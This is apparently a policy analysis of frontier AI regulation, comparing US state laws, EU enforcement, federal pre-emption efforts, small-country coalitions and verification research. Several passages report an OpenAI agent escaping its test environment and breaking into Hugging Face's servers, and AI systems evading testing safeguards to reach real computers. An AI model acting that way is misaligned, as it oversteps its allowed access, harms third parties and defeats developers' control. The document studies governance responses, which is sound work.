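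| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report before each release; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
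| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly audit by an independent outsider | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An operation is a single arithmetic step in training a model. The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

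In the EU, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that evaluators can get access to source code. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

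For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% penalty comes to $600 million, while California's cap for one violation is $1 million. A large developer could treat the California fine as a cost of doing business, although a public finding that it had broken a safety law might hurt it more than the fine.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. The rules are closer to licensing than the European and American laws are, but their main purpose is to control content. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and, as enacted, caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Britain had not introduced its promised binding rules by mid-2025. The United States has no federal statute for frontier developers. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new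 frontier models, but companies choose whether to take part.

### The first tests of enforcement

These laws have a short record. The Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer that ignored the EU's rules in their first year therefore faced no fine from Brussels.

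In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law.

A larger case began in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued, arguing that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes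 after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had run into the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards.

Public nuisance is a general legal claim much older than AI, so California did not need a frontier law to bring it. The remedies Bonta wants also go well beyond a $1 million fine, so ordinary law and a determined prosecutor may sometimes achieve more than a new statute.

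Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If he is right, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to learn what happened inside a lab, which strengthens the case for laws that require companies to report incidents before an investigator asks.

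Such laws could still miss a case like this one. Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, according to Latham & Watkins' summary. It also counts a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would include loss of control without requiring an injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Advocates could press the states to make the same change, which would take only a few words.

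### How the laws got weaker

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

New York legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90% after passing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it. A developer's first violation will cost it at most $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million, and the cap for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency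 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague wording may justify a clearer definition, but it does not explain the lower fines.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have meanwhile tried to override state laws. A valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law, a principle known as pre-emption. In November 2025, congressional Republicans wanted to add an override to the annual defence bill. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 36 states signed a letter against it. The Republicans later dropped the provision from the bill.

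Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way.

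None of these moves had the force of a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observed in late November, but they could still have an effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

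A federal statute would be a more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override state laws (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*).

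Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would override only weaker state laws and let stronger ones stand. Under the FRONTIER Act's approach, a modest federal law could block a strict state one. A summit declaration cannot crowd out stronger rules in this way because it cannot cancel a law.

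### What the New York campaign won and what it cost

New York's RAISE Act shows both what advocates can achieve and how much their opponents will spend. The act's author, state legislator Alex Bores, became the main target of Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund. In December 2025, the fund planned to spend "many millions" of dollars on advertisements against his campaign for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute, which describes itself as the world's largest AI think tank, has a little over 35 full-time staff for all its work in the United States and Europe.

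Supporters of the RAISE Act won a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within three days. It also lets New York's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules. Supporters had to accept fines 90% lower than they had wanted and wait an extra year. Even so, they obtained more from those developers than any summit has, because the Seoul commitments left companies free to publish late or not at all.

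Such spending may be partly meant to discourage other legislators. It did not stop Illinois, whose governor signed a similar law seven months later. The Illinois law also requires independent audits, which New York's does not. The advertising plan also suggests that opponents expect state laws to matter. They have little reason to spend millions opposing a declaration that costs companies nothing.

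These results do not show how much one more group would add with an extra year of work. State attorneys general, EPIC and several AI policy groups are already fighting the federal override, and opponents can spend more to counter any new campaign, so another organisation repeating the same message in Washington may change little. Fewer safety groups compete for the host's attention at a summit, so a newcomer might have more influence there, though over a much less valuable text.

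An additional group would probably contribute more to the technical work that follows a law, because that work attracts less attention. New York's Department of Financial Services has rules to write. By 2028, Illinois will need independent auditors who understand frontier models, and Latham & Watkins expects qualified candidates to be scarce. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a new official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to its sponsors' July outline. Organisations with technical staff could help with all of this, and the results would bind companies.

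The timing also favours working on national law over the next few months. A House with a Democratic majority takes over in January 2027 and will inherit the dispute over state AI laws. Whether Congress sets a minimum standard that states can exceed or overrides their laws could matter more to frontier developers than any outcome of the Geneva summit in June.

### The Future of Life Institute's four demands

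World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for cooperation and common testing standards at the Security Council. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), written that week by the president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to act immediately under its own law.

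Citing the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents, he wrote that companies have already lost control of their products, so nobody can trust them to regulate themselves, and that governments should protect the public as they do in other industries. He does not make one country's action depend on another's. The main attraction of national law over a text written by consensus is that a legislature needs only its own majority.

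The table compares his demands with the four laws described above.

| What Aguirre demanded | The closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licences before development and before release, with a guarantee that the system is controllable and safe | Developers publish frameworks and pre-release reports | No official has to approve a model in advance |
| Liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm | Fines; California's nuisance suit against OpenAI | Criminal penalties for executives |
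| A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems | Developers set their own risk thresholds and safeguards | A ban on any capability |
| Exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements | The Commission's power to seek withdrawal of a model from the EU | A comparable power in the three state laws |

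Licensing would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model once it has published its own account of the risks, and the state has to find a violation afterwards. With a licence, the developer would have to persuade a regulator first. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is controllable, so Aguirre's demand, taken literally, would stop frontier development until someone does. Supporters of a pause would welcome that, but legislators who have just cut a fine from $10 million to $1 million are unlikely to vote for it.

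The demands are therefore far from becoming law. They could still help a group choose its next amendment, since a state could add a power to suspend sales of a dangerous model without adopting full licensing.

### Would developers simply move?

A company that dislikes a rule can threaten to move elsewhere. The threat is most credible against limits on development, because a company could train a model in one country and sell it in another. It is much weaker against rules that apply wherever a company has customers, because the company would have to give up those customers as well as its offices to escape them. The EU's duties cover models on its market wherever the developer trained them, and Illinois's law covers any frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a model even partly within the state.

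This power comes from market access. The law scholar Anu Bradford described its best-known form, the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they need European customers and a single standard is cheaper to follow. US states may have a similar effect. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). They have an interest in a high figure, but Davis Wright Tremaine also concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states had effectively set a national standard, because developers will operate in them anyway.

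Companies do sometimes withhold a product. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because of uncertainty about regulation. Keeping a model out of a country also protects that country only partly, since a model trained and sold elsewhere can still attack its computers.

A further weakness is that much of the danger arises before a company has anything to sell. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that blocks one unsafe model would not address that. Aguirre's version is stronger because it would exclude the company from the market, so a developer that took reckless risks in its laboratory could lose sales of all its products there. Regulators would still need to learn of those risks through incident reports, whistleblowers or inspections.

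So far, AI companies seem more inclined to fight rules than to leave. xAI challenged Colorado's law in court, and Colorado then weakened it. Companies' threats to relocate may matter to advocacy groups mainly because they frighten legislators.

### Does fear of falling behind defeat the law anyway?

Fear of falling behind has shaped national policy too. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and British ministers appear to have delayed their own bill partly to protect investment. A legislature doesn't need consensus among countries, but it can still give in to the same worries that weaken a summit declaration.

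But legislators can build on a weakened law. New York copied California's definitions and lower fines, and Illinois then added compulsory audits to the shared text. According to Latham & Watkins, developers that already comply with the California and New York laws won't need to spend significantly more to comply with Illinois's for more than a year. Matching rules also put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors must follow them too. A state that goes much further than the others loses this protection, which helps explain why the three laws are so alike.

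The political fear can also shift quickly. According to Bullock, Trump administration officials who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security began to engage with them after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The June order on voluntary reviews followed. Advocates with a finished bill can use such a moment better than those who still have to draft one.

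### What can a country without a frontier developer do?

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a licensing law there would have no local laboratory to license. The EU shows that this need not matter much. Most of the leading developers that its AI Office can fine are American, and several have signed the EU's Code of Practice.

A small country has far less leverage. If Switzerland alone excluded a developer, the company would lose few customers, while Swiss businesses would lose a tool their competitors still had. Aguirre calls for every country to act, but this would give small states real power only if many acted at about the same time.

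Small countries can take less demanding steps alone. Illinois lets a developer meet its duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognised as substantially equivalent. A small country could likewise accept the documents that a company prepares for the EU, and require the company to report incidents to the country's authorities too. Companies would have little reason to leave if they could submit copies of reports they had already written. A small country can also let victims sue for harm that occurs on its territory, although a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets there.

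How much an advocacy group can gain from national law depends heavily on where it works. A group in Brussels, Sacramento or Washington can help write rules that reach the leading developers directly. But a group in a small country can gain much less from its own parliament, and a summit may be one of the few places where its government can press larger countries to act.

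## Would smaller coalitions achieve more than summits open to all?

A small country has little power over a reckless AI developer on its own, but a coalition of twenty willing countries could shut the developer out of a market worth keeping, without needing permission from Washington or Beijing. But the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading frontier developers, may not join. Strict terms would then bind governments that have few frontier models to regulate.

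Governments tried several small-group initiatives in the autumn of 2026, but none has produced binding rules yet. Political scientists have studied since the 1990s whether smaller coalitions achieve more, and campaigners against two kinds of weapon have tested the idea in practice.

### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that governments keep most of their treaty promises, even where nobody punishes violations. They concluded that treaties need little enforcement, and that most violations come from unclear wording or a shortage of money and staff. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments may keep their promises because they promise so little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it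 changes what states would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger penalties, they argued, because their members have more to gain from cheating.

For example, Anthropic kept the promise it made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but it had already published one eight months earlier. Anyone who counted that as a success for the summit would be looking at whether the company complied and overlooking how little the promise required it to change.

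*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) models how the order in which states join affects an agreement. If everyone joins at the start, the terms have to be acceptable to the least willing states, which can then resist any attempt to tighten them. If the states that want deep cooperation start alone, they can set strict terms and admit others as each becomes willing to meet them. In the model, a group that grew this way reached deeper cooperation than one that admitted everyone at once. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six members to 27, and each applicant had to accept the law that earlier members had made.

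Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that adding members weakens an agreement only if every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without weakening anyone else's commitments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly like this, giving poorer countries an extra ten years to comply. About two dozen countries signed at first, and every UN member state has since joined.

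The Montreal negotiators also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. But the United States, then a leading producer, pushed for the agreement, an advantage that an AI coalition lacks.

Gilligan's point suggests that governments in Geneva could each enter their own commitment in a common schedule, instead of following the usual practice of looking for one sentence that more than 90 signatories will accept. The host would not need to persuade any government to match another's commitment. But governments with frontier developers might commit to very little.

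### A worked example

In this invented example, five states negotiate a rule for frontier AI, with strictness running from 0 (no rule) to 10. The strictest rules they would accept are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1, respectively. The last two states hold 90% of the world's frontier computing, the chips used to train the most capable models. Multiplying an agreement's strictness by the share of this computing it covers gives a rough score.

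If all five states must agree, the strictest possible rule has a strictness of 1. It covers all the computing, so it scores 1 × 100% = 1.0. A coalition of the first three states can agree on a strictness of 6, but those states hold only 10% of the computing, so their rule scores 6 × 10% = 0.6. On these numbers, the summit text scores higher than the coalition's rule, despite being weaker.

The result reverses if the coalition can reach developers outside its borders. Suppose the three states have enough customers that some foreign companies follow the rule to keep selling there, as many do with EU law. If the rule then covers 40% of computing, the coalition scores 6 × 40% = 2.4. It needs to cover only about 17% to score higher than the consensus text.

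The table adds two arrangements, with the further assumption that the last two states each hold 45% of the computing and the first three split the remaining 10% equally.

| Arrangement | Strictness | Computing covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, by consensus | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| The three most willing | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| The three most willing, with market access | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Four states, without the most reluctant | 3 | 55% | 1.65 |
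| All five, each at its own limit | 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1 | 100% | 2.5 |

Gilligan's arrangement, in the last row, scores slightly higher than the coalition with market access. The row for four states shows that a coalition does not have to consist only of enthusiasts. Adding one of the two states with large computing resources nearly triples the small coalition's score, even though this halves the strictness.

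The example also shows why the order of joining matters. Suppose a serious incident persuades the fourth state to accept a rule of 6. If the three-state coalition already exists, the fourth can join it as it stands, and the score rises to 6 × 55% = 3.3. If all five had instead signed a text with a rule of 1, the fifth could still block any increase.

The score of 1.0 for the consensus text assumes that the most reluctant state would otherwise do nothing. If that state already followed a rule of 1, and the other four did at least as much, the text would change no state's behaviour and would be worthless in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

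Multiplying by a coalition's share of computing also assumes that danger falls in proportion to that share. But a single careless laboratory can cause some harms. If an escaped model would endanger everyone, overall safety is closer to that of the least careful state, and even a very strict coalition doesn't change it if that state stays out. Advocates who worry mainly about loss of control therefore have more reason to want the United States and China in any agreement than advocates who worry about, say, how many criminals get help from chatbots.

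### Landmines and autonomous weapons

The campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons both began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The landmine campaigners left that forum, while the campaigners against autonomous weapons are still there.

In May 1996, the convention's members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. Those that accepted drafted the treaty among themselves and could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

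The Mine Ban Treaty demanded a lot of its members, who had to give up a weapon that many of them owned. They have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and membership grew to over 160 states. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

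Those withdrawals show a risk of coalitions that exclude the most dangerous power. The members kept strict terms for a quarter of a century, but some dropped them when a neighbour that had never accepted them became a threat. Similarly, AI companies' own policies already allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

Landmines were also an easier subject than frontier AI. Much of the harm came from mines that members' own armies had laid or might lay, so a member that gave them up made its territory safer, whatever the United States did. A government gains little from promising to test frontier models if they are all developed abroad, unless it can make the foreign developers comply.

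Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, for more than a decade. The convention's week-long review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties.

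They did not get their negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see it less favorably. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

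The consensus rule gave Russia more power than majority voting would have. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Governments that want a treaty could therefore follow Axworthy's example and draft one outside the convention. They would probably finish sooner and write a stronger text. But Russia and the United States, whose armed forces are among the most likely to use such weapons, would be free to ignore it.

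Campaigners answer that even a treaty without the great powers can make a weapon disreputable. The landmine treaty partly supports this, since legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared and the United States mostly stopped using them. But a state can give up landmines without losing a war, and governments that regard AI as the basis of future military and economic power will be harder to shame into giving it up.

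### The coalitions of autumn 2026

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued for smaller meetings while the New Delhi summit was still in progress. Its paper *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". It recommended that experts or regional groups work out solutions in small settings before taking them to larger gatherings. It suggested scientist-led bodies, work on technical standards, and efforts to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks such as bioterrorism. States with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, could then promote the results.

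This is close to the sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, but their founders are governments that bind themselves first, while Chatham House mostly describes experts who prepare something for governments to adopt. Experts can agree quickly because they give nothing up. Chatham House also conceded that many international efforts are "a non-starter" without Washington and Beijing, and a small meeting doesn't change that by itself. Chatham House therefore advised champions of good governance to prepare plans for a crisis, when reluctant governments might become willing.

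Governments started to form small groups of their own seven months later, after a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into real computers. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a statement with eighteen other governments and the European Commission. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, in which the leaders make three requests:

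- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

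No AI summit declaration has gone as far as using the word "mandatory". The leaders' mention of thresholds also revives a subject that governments dropped between the Seoul and Paris summits. But the leaders addressed their strongest demand to companies, and none of them promised a law making testing compulsory. They asked others only to "explore" an international institution. The signatories have the means to do more, since they include Germany, Spain, Canada and the European Commission, which already enforces binding rules on frontier developers.

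A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

France brought some of the absentees in. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The published lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four research or civil society organisations, and notes that the list is open to additions. The latest official list, which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, has nine states:

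- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Dutch list also has nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Unlike the Canadian list, it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, although his government did not sign. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign either.

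The Paris Call makes more specific promises than the Nordic-led statement, but hedges them more heavily. Its signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of testing tools and results. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing practices. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports.

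Much of this is shallow by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's test, because requiring developers to evaluate their models in line with what they already do doesn't commit them to any change. The clearest exception is developers' promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Most release rules don't cover that stage, which is when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. The promise would be stronger if the text set a deadline for the mechanisms to work or named someone to check them.

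French safety groups disagreed about whether to support it. CeSIA thought it too weak, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. SaferAI, which had given companies' safety frameworks low scores, is on the Canadian list of supporters, along with several of the companies it had graded. Groups working in a smaller forum still have to choose between endorsing a modest text and criticising it.

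The two coalition texts compare with the New Delhi declaration as follows.

| | New Delhi declaration | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Signatories | 91 countries and organisations | 21 countries and the European Commission | 9 countries and 9 companies |
| United States and China | Both | Neither | Neither |
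| Approach to safeguards | Voluntary measures led by industry | Mandatory testing before release | Independent evaluation where appropriate; shutdown mechanisms |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None | None |

The wording became much stronger when the number of signatories fell from 91 to about 20, as the theory predicts, but not when the number of governments fell further, from about 20 to nine. This is probably because the Paris signatories included the developers, who had to accept every duty that fell on them, while the governments in September could ask for anything. A group's size matters less than whether it includes a member that would have to change its behavior.

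Including companies in the coalition still has an advantage. In the invented example, the three willing states could reach foreign developers only through their markets. In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their own government did not. The agreement therefore extends to a large share of frontier development without any threat to exclude them from members' markets. Holding the companies to it would require a law or conditions on access to those markets. Neither coalition has made sales in its members' countries depend on compliance.

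Both groups are also less representative than a summit. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan signed the September statement, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris, but the published lists include neither India nor any Latin American country. Chatham House warned that small gatherings can reproduce the inequalities of power that already hold back AI governance. Governments that had no part in writing the terms may see these groups as a rich countries' club and be slower to join later.

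Many advocates wanted something firmer than the Nordic-led statement or the Paris Call. In September 2026, civil society groups issued a statement on recursive self-improvement. Neither of the other two texts mentions recursive self-improvement, although the Paris signatories name "growing autonomy" and loss of control among the risks they want to reduce.

### Can a small group include the great powers?

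The smallest group that would cover most frontier computing has two members. In the invented example, a deal between the last two states at a strictness of 1 would score 0.9, almost as much as the consensus of all five. At a strictness of 3, it would score 2.7, more than any arrangement in the table, but the most reluctant state would have to accept a strictness three times its limit.

The United States and China have had few official talks about AI. They held the first in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, the bilateral agenda included a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

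That autumn's multilateral texts contain no sign that the dialogue has met. The Paris Call lists five earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Seoul commitments and a Security Council meeting on 23 September, but no US–China talks. This is weak evidence, since two rivals might meet in secret. But until both governments confirm a session, advocates would be wise to treat the dialogue as only an intention.

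An incident channel requires far less of rivals than a limit on development. Each side keeps its models and its secrets, and only has to warn the other when something dangerous escapes. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. An AI channel could also be useful, even if it never leads to a treaty. Outsiders would have little influence over it, though, because two rival governments can negotiate it in private, without anyone else's signature.

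Britain is trying a somewhat larger group. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India. After the Paris meeting, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

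G20 leaders work by consensus, so a British text would face the same vetoes as a summit declaration. But Britain has an advantage as chair because it has already signed the Paris Call and could propose wording that nine governments and several American companies have accepted.

Starting with a small coalition and then widening it has worked before. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI. In June, the G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China and Russia. But those principles were general and non-binding. A standard for independent testing would require more of the same governments, so the quick success in 2019 is a poor guide to how they would respond.

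The UN has the widest membership, so agreement there is the hardest to negotiate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned at the Security Council meeting on 23 September that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Two months later, in Barbados, António Guterres called for a global framework within a year.

Guterres's timetable looks optimistic. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to deliver the framework. He had also set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the Geneva conference missed it days before he spoke in Barbados. A General Assembly majority could adopt a framework over President Trump's objections, but the Assembly's resolutions generally do not bind states, and the result might be another text that the countries with frontier developers disregard.

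### Are coalitions alternatives to the summits or products of them?

An advocate who gives up on summits to build coalitions may lose a source of coalition members. The Paris Call came partly out of the summit series. Its signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork and want to use the international network of testing institutes that governments agreed to form in Seoul. Supporters on the Canadian list include AI Safety Connect, which developed as a side event to the summits, and LawZero, the organisation of Yoshua Bengio, whose safety report the Bletchley Park summit commissioned.

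The governments overlap too. Seven of the ten countries whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration appear on the September or November lists (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom), and the European Commission signed in September. Italy, South Korea and the United States are on neither list.

That overlap may not come from the summits, because these are wealthy countries that cooperate on most things and might have signed similar texts without any AI summit. The Seoul company commitments are therefore the strongest evidence of influence, since the Paris signatories took over a specific practice as well as a set of partners. There were existing frameworks to "build on" because companies had written them, and most of those companies started after Seoul.

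Other evidence suggests that the coalitions have little to do with the recent summits. The Nordic-led statement mentions no AI summit. Its leaders cite AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Both texts appeared within months of those incidents, outside the summit calendar, and address the frontier risks that the New Delhi declaration left out. Macron would have had less reason to call a separate meeting if the summits had been addressing those risks.

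The early, narrow summits thus seem to have supplied material that the coalitions used, and alarm prompted them to act. The later, larger summits contributed little that either coalition used. On this evidence, a group could skip negotiating a broad declaration without harming the coalitions, but it would lose something if it also stopped meeting the officials and researchers who attend the summits.

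Summits could still help a coalition to grow. The founders in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account need to find states that have become willing to join, and most governments will be in Geneva for the summit in June 2027. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts the summit after that, signed the Nordic-led statement. Switzerland can give the members a room and a slot in the programme without asking other delegations to approve the coalition's text, although it was not on the statement's original list of signatories and is not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

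A smaller coalition's members would need results to show. The Paris signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format but set no date. Advocates could ask Britain, Canada, France and Japan, which have testing institutes, to publish the first results before the Geneva summit opens. Any of the four could do so alone, and governments deciding whether to join could then see what membership involves.

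## Would the same effort achieve more in verification research?

Two rival governments may refuse to sign a binding limit on frontier AI, even if both prefer it to an unlimited race, because neither can tell whether the other is complying. Verification removes that obstacle by letting each side check. Funding verification research doesn't directly produce an agreement, but it could make later negotiations more productive, at a summit or elsewhere.

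Verification tools are immature, very few engineers work on them, and governments may never use them. The case for verification research therefore depends on how developed the methods are and whether anyone in power wants them.

### Why rivals need to check on each other

Suppose two governments each value a joint pause at 3 and a race at 1. A government that races in secret while the other pauses gets 4, and the one it deceives gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer a joint pause. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares AI agreements to this kind of dilemma and concludes that without verification, states may be unable to reach otherwise desirable deals.

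If inspections catch a cheater before it gains an advantage and while the other side can still respond, the other side resumes development and both end up with 1. If this happens with probability *p*, cheating yields 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* on average, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 from keeping to the pause once *p* exceeds one third. On these invented numbers, even a one-in-two chance of catching a cheater that early is enough to make the pause hold.

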